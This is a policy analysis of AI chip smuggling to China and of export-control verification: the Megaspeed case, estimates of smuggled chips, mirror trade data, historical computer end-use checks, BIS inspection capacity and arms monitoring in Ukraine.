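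The U.S. Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia what it had sold to the company, directly or through others, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police made an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, according to *Megablacklisted* (2026), the aggregator Freedom Bunker's summary of a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments.

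Singapore therefore cooperated with the most important step BIS could take abroad. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, 17 months later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several other departments had supported a listing for months but that the decision belonged to Commerce. A criminal investigation can be a good reason to delay a public listing, which warns the suspect, but the delay left other suppliers without official notice to stop selling.

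Shipping records that Reuters reviewed show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit, according to The Straits Times. The dates suggest that some shipments came after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, so some server makers may have kept supplying it. A registry open to BIS would have shown any such sales, provided the entries linked the Indonesian subsidiary to Megaspeed.

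Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the listed companies were or would become involved in diversion. The listing is not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything. BIS also listed six other companies, including Speedmatrix and a Singapore unit of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denied ever having diverted restricted chips.

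Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the listing would have little effect because it lacked a footnote that extends such bans to more foreign-made goods. BIS rejected this, and a spokesman said exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS has the better argument for advanced chips, since its worldwide foreign direct product rule already covers them. The missing footnote may still matter for less powerful chips, as the Tom's Hardware headline *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* suggests.

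### Nvidia's replies

A plea deal over H100s that reached China makes it hard to maintain the claim Nvidia once made, reported by Tom's Hardware, that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". In 2024, Nvidia was worried enough to ask Dell and Supermicro to audit customers in Southeast Asia, according to a report by The Information cited by TweakTown.

It also argues, Jacobs reports, that diverted servers are a poor purchase because they receive no official support or software updates. That does make a server less valuable, especially if it breaks down, but a Chinese buyer who can't lawfully get the same chip may accept it. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

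Bessent asked publicly whether Nvidia had known its client and made a serious effort to prevent leaks. Nvidia says it has since formed a committee to oversee export controls and national security risks. Any estimate of the number of missing chips depends on Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's purchases and its count of the chips at Megaspeed's sites.

### Why the estimates differ

The main public figures measure different things. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counted only shipments whose documents named a restricted chip. Epoch AI tried to estimate all smuggling, including undiscovered cases.

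| Source | Period | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | All chips smuggled into China | About 140,000 |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | All computing capacity smuggled into China | 660,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records | $3.2 billion |
| The Information | Not established | Chips allegedly moved by one network | 240,000 |
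| C4ADS | 2023–25 | Shipments that named restricted Nvidia chips | 50 shipments, $13.4 million |

Most of the difference between the first two estimates comes from an extra year of smuggling and from newer chips. An *H100-equivalent* is a unit of computing capacity, and one B200 counts as more than two. Epoch AI's 660,000 H100-equivalents come to about 466,000 actual chips, and it estimates that 169,000 of those were smuggled in 2024. The CNAS estimate for the same year was about 140,000, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000.

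Epoch AI estimated its figure in two ways and combined the results. The first starts with the known cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The New York case accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000, so these two unproven cases make up almost 90 per cent of the documented total. Epoch AI allows for this by assuming that between half and all of the New York servers reached China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It also assumes that reports are about 80 per cent accurate. It then divides the result by the share of smuggling that is discovered, which it guesses is about 25 per cent.

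A simplified calculation using the middle of each range gives 106,000 H100-equivalents for New York, 56,000 for Megaspeed and 28,000 for everything else, or 190,000 in all. Multiplying by 0.8 for accuracy leaves 152,000, and dividing that by 0.25 gives about 610,000. Epoch AI's full model draws each uncertain number at random many times, and its median is 530,000.

The total depends most on the guessed detection rate. The same 152,000 implies a total of 190,000 if 80 per cent of smuggling is detected, and 1.5 million if only 10 per cent is. Those two results span nearly all of Epoch AI's range for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI based its central guess of 25 per cent on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

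The Earthmade charges support the idea that many cases were still unknown. They concern shipments from 2023 and 2024 but came five months after Epoch AI published its list, which doesn't include Earthmade. At $35,000 a chip, $300 million would buy about 8,600 chips. Adding these to the 660,000 would count them twice, because Epoch AI had already allowed for undiscovered cases.

Epoch AI's second method multiplies the number of sellers of restricted chips in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for chips that users import without a broker. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The figures for sellers largely follow earlier work by CNAS (2025), which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed implied about 100,000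 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS called this data "patchy and likely unreliable". Several brokers may have advertised the same chips, or chips they only hoped to obtain.

The two methods roughly agree, but their ranges are so wide that some agreement was likely anyway. They also share evidence from several known cases. The combined estimate makes a total of a few thousand chips very unlikely, but it is too imprecise to show whether smuggling supplied a sixth of China's AI computing capacity or half of it.

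With a registry and random inspections, officials could measure the share of chips that are missing instead of relying on a guess about detection. If 5 per cent of the registered chips in a region were missing, a random sample of 500 would include about 25 of them on average. Officials could then say with 95 per cent confidence that the true share was between about 3 and 7 per cent. They would need access to every site in the sample and a test that replicas could not pass.

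### When Chinese and Malaysian trade records disagree

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on known cases. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs an import. These paired records are called *mirror trade data*. According to a September 2026 study summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the $3.2 billion gap "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

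The inference depends on smugglers having more reason to lie about a shipment in Malaysia, where officials may stop it, than in China, where trading in these chips is not illegal. If smugglers declare servers as something else when the shipment leaves Malaysia but as servers when it arrives in China, the goods appear only in the Chinese total. Malaysian customs found false descriptions in both of its large seizures in 2026, which fits this pattern.

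If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of servers at the price in the Earthmade order, it would represent about 11,400 servers, or 91,000 H100s. If Chinese customs recorded black-market prices 1.5 to 2 times higher, the total would fall to between 46,000 and 61,000 H100s. This single route would therefore account for about 10% to 20% of Epoch AI's figure of 466,000 chips.

But trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going. If a Malaysian factory sells ordinary servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which sells them on to Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Goods that only pass through a free zone may not enter Malaysia's export figures.

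The two customs services may also classify the same machine differently. Nvidia puts complete systems under one customs code and graphics cards under another, and the codes don't separate AI servers from cheap laptops, as Tom's Hardware noted. If Malaysia counted some servers as computer parts, they could be missing from its server export figures without anyone having lied.

Even if Malaysia did fail to record a shipment, the shipment might have been lawful under US rules. It could have held ordinary servers without AI chips, or H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia could sell to China without a special licence until April 2025.

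Differences in price and timing explain much less of the gap. Import values usually include freight and insurance, but adding 10 per cent to Malaysia's $0.6 billion would narrow the gap by only $60 million. Servers that left in December and arrived in January make little difference to a two-year total.

For the smuggled amount to be below $1 billion, innocent explanations would have to account for $2.2 billion, or 58 per cent of everything China recorded. Sales through Hong Kong and free-zone traffic might be that large. One test is whether Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong are big enough to fill the gap. Another is price, since a shipment at $280,000 a unit is unlikely to be laptops. A third is whether a similar gap existed before October 2022, when there were not yet any AI chip controls to evade.

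The gap could also understate the smuggling. Smugglers who send chips through Hong Kong, or who also misdescribe them to Chinese customs, may leave no trace in either country's server figures. The comparison works only while both governments publish detailed statistics. China could hide the evidence by publishing less, without refusing any request from the United States.

Mirror data would complement a registry because it can reveal a diversion route without identifying individual chips. BIS could use the gap in the trade figures to justify more inspections in Malaysia, but it would need Malaysia's shipment records to work out which companies to visit.

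### The 50 shipments C4ADS found

C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is close to the price of one server with eight H100s. The total is less than half a per cent of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian records.

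The difference comes mostly from how C4ADS searched. It counted a shipment only if the documents explicitly mentioned a restricted chip, so it would have missed any that smugglers had described as spare parts. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Its figure is a minimum for shipments with revealing paperwork, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the whole trade.

These records give much more detail about each shipment than national totals do, but they still need interpretation. Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, which could explain why some chips went there from Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Testing would not explain why some then went on to Hong Kong. The same article reports that one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. If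 that sum is part of the $13.4 million, one day accounts for about two-thirds of the total, so the total is a weak basis for estimating a yearly flow.

C4ADS also found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026. These records name the final buyer, information that American and Southeast Asian officials usually lack. To connect the chips to a first sale, a registry would also need their serial numbers, which the Chinese buyers and the small companies that sold to them are best placed to supply.

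## How have export controls tracked computers and other civilian goods abroad?

Governments tried to track exported computers decades before AI chips existed. During the Cold War, the United States relied on certificates from the importing country's government. In 1997, Congress ordered the Commerce Department to inspect every powerful computer sold to certain countries. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now visits a small selection of foreign buyers each year. Each method has needed the host government's help, though not always at the same step.

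### Import certificates under CoCom

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was a group of Western governments that restricted sales of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc and China from about 1950 until 1994. Its members included Japan and most of NATO. They agreed on lists of goods to control, but each member issued licences under its own law. An American official who licensed a computer for West Germany therefore needed some assurance that it would not go on to Moscow.

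Suppose a West German engineering company ordered an American computer in 1985. It would first ask its own government for an import certificate, declaring that it would bring the computer into West Germany and would not re-export it without permission. After an official validated the certificate, the company would post it to the American seller, who would file it with the application for a US export licence and ship the computer once the licence was granted. If the US government wanted proof that the computer had arrived, West German customs would confirm this on a second document, the *delivery verification*, which the company would send to the seller to pass on to the US government.

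The procedure is still part of American rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 748* describes the certificate that an American importer obtains for a foreign supplier. American officials may require a certificate from the buyer's country for arms exports, and the exporter must then submit the original with its licence application, according to LegalFix's *§ 123.14*. The procedure has also spread beyond CoCom's members. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) listed Argentina's export-control commission among the foreign bodies that ran such systems.

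With an import certificate, the buyer makes its promise to its own government instead of to a foreign seller. If the engineering company had sent its computer to Moscow, it would have broken West German law, and West German investigators could have searched its offices. No American had to visit, because the American and West German governments both used CoCom's lists and so controlled the same computers. The system should therefore have worked among CoCom members, though this reasoning doesn't show how often it did.

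The certificate's promise depends on the importing country's own export controls, because the arms-export rule, in FindLaw's copy, forbids sending the goods on "except in accordance with export control regulations of the importing country". The delivery verification confirms only that the buyer received the goods, according to ClassWeekly's *Delivery Verification Procedure for Imports*, not where they went afterwards.

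Governments outside CoCom had not agreed to refuse re-exports to the Soviet Union, so smugglers looked for a first buyer in one of those countries. In November 1983, customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized Soviet-bound parts of a VAX 11/782, a powerful computer made by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation. A West German dealer had first routed the machine through a company in South Africa, which was not a CoCom member. Swedish customs chose to stop its part of the shipment even though Sweden wasn't a member either.

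Malaysia could adopt much of this procedure for AI servers. Its trade ministry would then know who was importing chips, which Johari told Parliament it does not know now. The paperwork would be manageable, because one certificate can cover a shipment of a thousand servers. But for the Gigabyte rack, a delivery verification would have confirmed only that the rack reached Malaysia, and Gigabyte already had records of that sale. The buyer's promise not to re-export the rack would also have depended on Malaysian export law, which is awkwardly tied to weapons programmes. CoCom's members shared a control list and an adversary, but Malaysia has no such agreement with the United States about China, which is Malaysia's largest trading partner.

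### The order to visit every computer

In 1996, the Clinton administration let exporters sell many high-performance computers to civilian buyers without a licence, and left the exporters to determine whether a buyer really was civilian. In 1997, several computers went without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China, according to *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits government programmes for Congress.

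Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which became law on 18 November 1997. The new duties covered computers that could perform more than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). They applied to sales to 50 countries that raised military or weapons-proliferation concerns, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. For computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, an exporter with a civilian buyer had to notify the Commerce Department before the sale, and several agencies then had ten days to demand a licence application. After shipment, Commerce had to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS, even if the sale had not needed a licence.

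Teams, usually of two agents, flew out for two or three weeks at a time, and commercial officers at American embassies made other visits. They had to record each computer's serial number and full address, and find out whether anyone had upgraded or resold it. They also had to ask who could use the computer remotely and for what purpose, which is the question behind the November 2026 rule.

Exporters had to record each sale's shipment date, the intended use, and the name and address of the end user and every intermediary, according to an earlier GAO report. Together with the inspectors' notes, these records contained most of what a chip registry would need, including serial numbers, which BIS's new monthly reports do not include. But the exporter's records ended with its own sale, so Commerce would usually have needed a visit to learn that a computer had been transferred to someone else in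 the same country.

The advance notices let the agencies block sales without help from foreign governments. Between February 1998 and March 1999, exporters sent in 938 notices. The agencies let 828 sales go ahead and demanded licence applications for 101. Commerce approved 16 of those applications, refused 6 and returned the other 79 without a decision, which also blocked the sales. Nine of the 101 were for buyers who had received powerful computers without a licence before the new procedure began. Some exporters avoided the procedure by withdrawing the application and selling the customer a computer just below the limit.

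### One visit in China

Exporters reported 390 computer sales in the first year, but Commerce had completed visits to check on only 104 of them when it reported to Congress.

| Country | Computers exported | Checks completed | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
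| 14 other countries | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Commerce checked one computer in China and 103 of 199 (about 52 per cent) in other countries, where it had plans or pending requests to check most of the rest.

Until June 1998, China did not allow such visits, on grounds of sovereignty, and 105 of the 191 computers had arrived by then. That month, Commerce and China's trade ministry reached a nonbinding arrangement that permitted visits under certain conditions. One was an *end-user certificate*, a document from the Chinese government about the buyer. Another 82 computers arrived later without certificates, so Commerce could not visit those either.

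Although an importing government can block inspections by withholding certificates, China's government was only partly to blame for those 82. Commerce did not require American exporters to obtain the certificates until February 1999, about eight months after agreeing to the arrangement.

Commerce told GAO that it would be futile to seek visits to any of these computers. Congress had ordered Commerce to check them, but American law did not control access to computer rooms in China.

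Commerce reported that all 104 completed checks were favourable, meaning that inspectors had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of the sale. That total excluded a check in which officials discovered that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user, apparently in violation of US export rules. Commerce had opened an investigation and had not yet completed that check.

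The perfect score is also almost no evidence about China, where Commerce checked only one of 191 computers. Suppose buyers had diverted five of the 390 computers. If Commerce had picked its 104 at random from all 390, it would have had about a 79 per cent chance of checking at least one of the five. But if all five were in China, its single check there would have had a 2.6 per cent chance of finding one.

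In May 2000 testimony published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, GAO said that these visits could help detect and deter the physical diversion of a computer but did not verify what it was used for. An inspector can see that a computer is in the right room at a university, but it is much harder to tell whether someone ran a weapons simulation on it the week before.

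### Why the computer rules loosened

The law fixed the limit at 2,000 MTOPS while computers quickly got faster and cheaper. If the number of exported computers above the limit had doubled every year, Commerce's visits would have risen from 390 in the first year to 3,120 in the fourth. Commerce told GAO that the checks were already taking staff away from investigations and would soon be impossible to carry out.

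GAO was not convinced, because Commerce could not name a case in which these visits had prevented another check and had not analyzed when the task would become impossible. GAO was right that the evidence was thin, but Commerce was probably right that the visits would become harder to keep up with. The duty to visit every machine meant that the work would grow with sales, and Commerce had no commitment of additional inspectors to match.

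In July 1999, the administration raised the licence limit for civilian buyers from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS. It announced that the limit for advance notices would rise from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS six months after it reported the change to Congress. GAO objected in its 2000 testimony that officials had based the relaxation on what manufacturers said they would soon mass-produce, rather than on actual sales. The requirement to send notices ended on 20 March 2001, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*.

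The duty to visit lasted longer. The 1999 changes kept it for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS, including many that no longer needed a license. Years later, the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* still described repeal of these controls as a possible agenda item for Congress. In 2021, the EAR still had a section on post-shipment reporting for high-performance computers.

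Officials face similar pressure with AI chips. If a registry covers every chip above a fixed performance level, it will grow as ordinary chips get faster. Older chips will drop out if officials keep raising that level, even though they are still useful to buyers in China. Although the H100 will not become ordinary office equipment, BIS has already relaxed its policy on H200-class chips.

### How BIS checks buyers today

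BIS no longer tries to visit everything. Its *end-use checks* are either pre-license checks, made before BIS approves the export, or post-shipment verifications, made after the goods arrive. In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. These checks cover every kind of item under the EAR, from firearms to machine tools, and the report doesn't give a figure for AI chips.

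A specialist at BIS starts a check by looking through shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for a suspicious sale. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An *export control officer*, a BIS official stationed at an American embassy or consulate, then works with the embassy and the host government to arrange a site visit, sees whether the goods are there and writes a report. The specialist recommends a rating, and a supervisor decides. A "favorable" rating means the buyer is following the rules, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer had disappeared or refused to let the officer in.

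A foreign government can most easily stop a check while it is being scheduled. It can refuse, insist on sending its own officials along, or take months to answer.

Export control officers did about 88 per cent of the checks in fiscal 2025, or roughly 1,620. BIS had 11 of these officers in 2025 according to a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), or 12 according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). With 12 officers, each did an average of 135 checks, or more than one every two working days. That leaves little time to examine a data centre with thousands of servers.

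Other American officials, including visiting BIS agents and staff from the Commerce Department's trade-promotion arm, do the remaining checks. In a 2025 report on firearms exports, GAO warned that BIS had not given the trade-promotion staff guidance and so could not be sure they were qualified or impartial. The worry is reasonable because these staff spend most of their time helping American companies sell abroad.

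There is no clear public figure for how many export control officers cover Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a regional office at the US embassy in Singapore, which works with several governments in the area. The House amendment notes that one officer often covers several countries and that dozens of countries have no assigned officer.

### More money, and how BIS spends its checks

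BIS's enforcement arm has been growing. It had $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, the testimony of the official in charge of it (Peters, 2026). By July 2026, its funding for fiscal 2026 was $122 million, and BIS was asking Congress for $301 million for fiscal 2027. The request would increase enforcement positions from 299 to 669 and enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

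The 25 officials may include people other than export control officers, so it isn't certain that BIS doubled its inspectors in a year. If all 25 made visits and BIS spread them evenly over the 73 countries where it made checks in 2025, each would cover about three countries. With 65 officials, there would be nearly one per country.

BIS as a whole received $235 million for fiscal 2026 and requested $450 million for 2027 (Torres 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). More money alone may not be enough. BIS's funded positions had already risen from 403 in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, and GAO found in 2025 that the agency still had no long-term plan for what staff it needed.

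Two audits in 2026 suggest that BIS also made poor use of the checks it had the resources to make. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), published in May, asked specialists how they chose which shipments to check. One searched records from the past 12 months, and another went back five years. Most did not mention using BIS's guide to its priorities, and one was unfamiliar with it. They searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, with spreadsheets, and a senior official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack".

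A chip registry would give the specialists a list of chips, owners and serial numbers from which a computer could draw a random sample, and each officer would know what to look for on arrival. Auditors who reviewed 157 checks under the current system found that specialists had left supporting records or evidence out of the case system for 111 of them. For seven, the specialists could not find any documents, including the officer's trip report.

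The second audit covered checks in China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024. BIS approved 642 checks in those five years, while American exporters sent about 9.3 million shipments there, or roughly 14,600 for every check. This ratio makes BIS look worse than it is, because the total includes ordinary goods that don't need inspection. But the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June, also found that BIS had not properly finished 99 of the 642 checks. It had never carried out 23. In most of the other 76, the visit had taken place but BIS had not closed the file. Half of those 76 files had been open for more than a year.

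No foreign government caused these delays. The case system could not send reminders, and BIS managers learned of the problem from the auditors. In 13 of the cases, BIS had failed to add Chinese companies with poor inspection results to the watch list it uses when reviewing licence applications.

### When a government delays or refuses

When BIS cannot confirm the legitimacy of a foreign party to a sale, it can add that party to the *Unverified List*. A listed company loses the use of licence exceptions, and must sign a statement about what it will do with American goods before it can receive controlled items that need no licence. The Unverified List is much milder than the Entity List because the company can still buy American goods.

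In October 2022, BIS set a timetable for cases in which a host government prevents a check on a company. If the government has prevented the check for 60 days after BIS requested it, BIS begins to add the company to the Unverified List. If there has still been no check 60 days after the listing, BIS begins to move the company to the Entity List. This penalizes the company for its government's decision, even if the company was willing to be inspected, but it gives the government a reason to allow checks if it wants local firms to keep buying American technology.

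The figures for China and Hong Kong are consistent with the new policy having worked. BIS recorded 62 checks there in fiscal 2022 and 238 in fiscal 2023, which began a few days before the policy. The number fell to 174 in 2024 but was still about twice the level of 2020 and 2021. The policy may not explain the whole increase, because BIS was also looking in Hong Kong for goods bound for Russia.

BIS seldom used the milder list. The May audit looked at 94 checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023, all linked to Russia or Belarus, that had ended with an unverified rating. BIS added companies to the Unverified List after eight of them. In 19 other cases, specialists told the auditors that they should have nominated a company. One of these companies had not replied to the request for a visit and had no premises at its supposed address in Hong Kong. The officer had recommended listing it, and supervisors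 blamed staff turnover for the failure to act. Companies and their governments are unlikely to worry much about a listing when BIS follows through so unreliably.

An earlier BIS programme for trusted buyers in China shows why a company's consent to inspection may not be enough. BIS allowed approved companies, known as validated end users, to receive some goods without individual licences or the usual check after shipment. In return, the companies agreed to let American officials review their sites. eWeek reported that GAO found Commerce had reached no agreement with China's government on carrying out those reviews. Commerce replied that it could use a classified agreement from 2004. BIS revoked validated end-user authorisations in China in September 2025.

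Singapore has been more welcoming. On 17 November 2026, its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the government could help the United States check companies there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. He also said Singapore knew exactly how the chips in its own data centres were deployed. But sellers bill many chips to Singapore and deliver them elsewhere, and BIS would need a similar offer from the receiving country to check those.

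Access doesn't guarantee a quick result either, as the 17 months between the visit to Megaspeed and its listing showed.

### What changes with AI chips

The 1998 law failed most visibly in China, but Commerce would have struggled to apply it to AI chips even in friendly countries because there are so many of them. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 GPUs in about three years. At eight GPUs per server, that is at least 17,000 servers, more than 40 times the number of computers that Commerce had to visit worldwide in the law's first year. At the current rate of end-use checks, and with one server per check, BIS would need more than nine years to see them all, even if it checked nothing else.

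Random sampling removes most of this difficulty. Suppose a million registered chips sit in 200 foreign data centres, with 5,000 in each. To check a random sample of 500 chips, inspectors would have to visit about 184 of the data centres. BIS made ten times that many checks in fiscal 2025, though each of these visits would take longer than a normal one because inspectors would have to find particular chips. If the chips were scattered among thousands of small owners, inspectors might need close to 500 visits, or about 27 per cent of the 2025 total. BIS, which hopes to have 65 officials overseas, could make either number of visits.

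AI chips held by large users may be easier to check than the computers of 1998. Commerce's inspectors had to look for single machines in universities, telephone companies and distributors' premises, whereas large users of AI chips keep thousands in one building, with a power supply that is difficult to hide. Chips held by resellers and small cloud companies would be harder to check, and they are also the most likely to be moved.

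Resale is a bigger problem for AI chips than volume. The licences that Commerce approved in 1998 and 1999 after an objection prohibited re-export or transfer without its approval, and required the exporter to confirm that the computer had been delivered and installed. The exporter could do this because it often knew the customer and the room where the computer would be installed. A server with H100s may be resold several times before anyone switches it on. Its chips also fetch a much higher price in China, so an owner can have a good reason to sell them even after passing an inspection.

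More frequent visits would help somewhat. If BIS visited a site on one random day each year, a company that kept its servers for six months and then sold them would have an even chance of passing that year's check. Two visits on independently chosen random days would reduce the chance to one in four, and four visits to one in sixteen. But each extra visit needs the host's permission again, and a company that hears of it a week ahead has time to borrow some servers or set out replicas like those prosecutors describe in the New York case.

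The October 2022 timetable is also slow compared with how quickly someone can move a server. A government that wanted to protect a smuggler could delay a check for 60 days before BIS began to list the company, and for another 60 days after the listing before BIS began to impose anything stronger. A freight company can fly the servers to Shenzhen in a day, and a shell company could sell everything and close before the first deadline.

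## What have records of exported arms and nuclear material achieved?

The United States already keeps records much like a chip registry for two kinds of exports. The Defense Department lists sensitive weapons abroad by serial number, while the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) record shipments of uranium and plutonium by quantity. Foreign governments have promised not to pass on the weapons or the nuclear material without American consent. Auditors found large gaps in both records. The weapons record for Ukraine improved quickly once staff had the rules and tools to update it, but the agencies responsible for the nuclear record denied that they needed a fuller one.

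### Consent before a weapon moves on

A government that receives American weapons needs written consent from the State Department before it transfers them, disposes of them or changes their use, unless the original agreement already allowed this. The Defense Department inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) describes this rule. If a NATO country wants to give Ukraine some of its American-made Stinger missiles, it has to ask the State Department first, even though it owns the missiles and the United States supports Ukraine.

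The arms rule is stricter than the EAR, which require a licence for only some re-exports of AI chips. It also binds the government that receives the arms. That government puts its future arms supplies at risk if it breaks its promise, and it can order its own army to open a depot to inspectors. By contrast, the Netherlands promises nothing when the Dutch distributor buys a machine with eight H100s, and its officials may not know about the sale.

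The State Department uses its Blue Lantern programme to check on weapons that American companies sell abroad commercially. Like BIS's end-use checks, these cover selected transactions, and officials can make them before granting a licence, before shipment or after delivery. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that officials found inconsistencies or could not verify licence information in more than 40 per cent of the cases they closed in fiscal 2019, and that less than a third of closed cases were unfavourable in fiscal 2025.

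Neither figure measures how often exports are diverted, because a case can have an unfavourable result when a buyer's address doesn't match the licence application, and officials probably check suspicious sales more often than ordinary ones. The fall may mean that buyers have become more honest, or that officials chose different cases.

### Finding every weapon once a year

The Defense Department goes further for weapons that the US government itself supplies. Its *enhanced end-use monitoring* covers items that contain sensitive technology, are easy to divert or could do serious harm in the wrong hands. The list includes Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, Javelin anti-tank missiles and night-vision devices.

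In peacetime, the military service that ships a weapon sends its serial number to a help desk, which enters it in a central database. American embassy staff in the receiving country must find the weapon and check its number within 90 days of its arrival. They must do so again every year, and also inspect the recipient's storage sites for such weapons. If the recipient fires or loses a weapon, it must report this so that staff can mark the entry inactive. A chip registry with annual inspections of every chip would involve the same steps, except for recording weapons that have been fired.

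The war in Ukraine tested the system under very bad conditions. By 2 June 2023, Ukraine had received monitored weapons worth about $1.699 billion. Officials blacked out the number of items in the public version of DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024), but Burrow's *US Improperly Tracks Nearly $2 Billion in Weapons for Ukraine* (2024) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 40,000. Inventories were overdue for 60 per cent of the items, worth $1.005 billion (59 per cent of the total value).

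The war explains much of this. The State Department ordered most embassy staff out of Kyiv on 12 February 2022, and the US military suspended inspections six days later. Thousands of weapons then arrived when almost nobody was there to count them. Even a year later, the official who made inventories inside Ukraine was aiming to do about two a month. At that rate, checking 40,000 items in a year would have meant checking about 1,700 on each trip. Many weapons also went to the front within days, and staff could not safely inspect them there.

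Other causes had little to do with the fighting. The Defense Department had no procedure for monitoring weapons in a war zone until December 2022. An Air Force office responsible for one type of missile had not been sending in serial numbers because it did not know it had to. In February 2023, the database lacked more than half of the Stinger gripstocks (reusable firing units) that Ukraine had received. The help desk had overlooked a March 2022 email from the Army with some of their serial numbers, and entered them 14 months later. The database also contained impossible inspection dates, including some in 1970.

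The same sort of error could easily occur in a chip registry. Nvidia might send BIS a perfect list of serial numbers, but the list would be useless for tracing a seized server if nobody had loaded it into the database.

### Who did the counting

The inspector general examined a sample of 174 weapons that had entered the database between October 2022 and early February 2023. American staff had inventoried 47 of them in a neighbouring country before they crossed the border, and 15 more inside Ukraine. Ukrainian forces had inventoried 73. Nobody had inventoried the other 39, which made up 22 per cent of the sample.

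Ukrainian forces had done more than half of the inventories by design. In late 2022, the United States and Ukraine agreed that Ukraine would inventory most monitored weapons every three months and night-vision devices every six months. American officials gave the Ukrainians ten barcode scanners and, from December, accepted their results from places where Americans could not safely go.

The overdue share fell from 87 per cent in February 2023 to 60 per cent in June and 56 per cent in July. DoD OIG's follow-up found that it was 12 per cent by the end of May 2024. The value of monitored weapons had grown to $2.61 billion by then, but only about $200 million worth were overdue for inventory. The value of weapons with up-to-date inventories had more than tripled, from about $0.7 billion to $2.4 billion. Better American procedures contributed, including sending more serial numbers before shipment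 and providing more training at the border depots.

This is good evidence that officials can repair a poor record while new items are still arriving. It is weaker evidence that the United States can keep such a record without the recipient's help, because much of the repair came from Ukrainian self-reporting. A barcode scan by the recipient also proves less than an inspection, because a dishonest soldier could sell a launcher and keep its label to scan.

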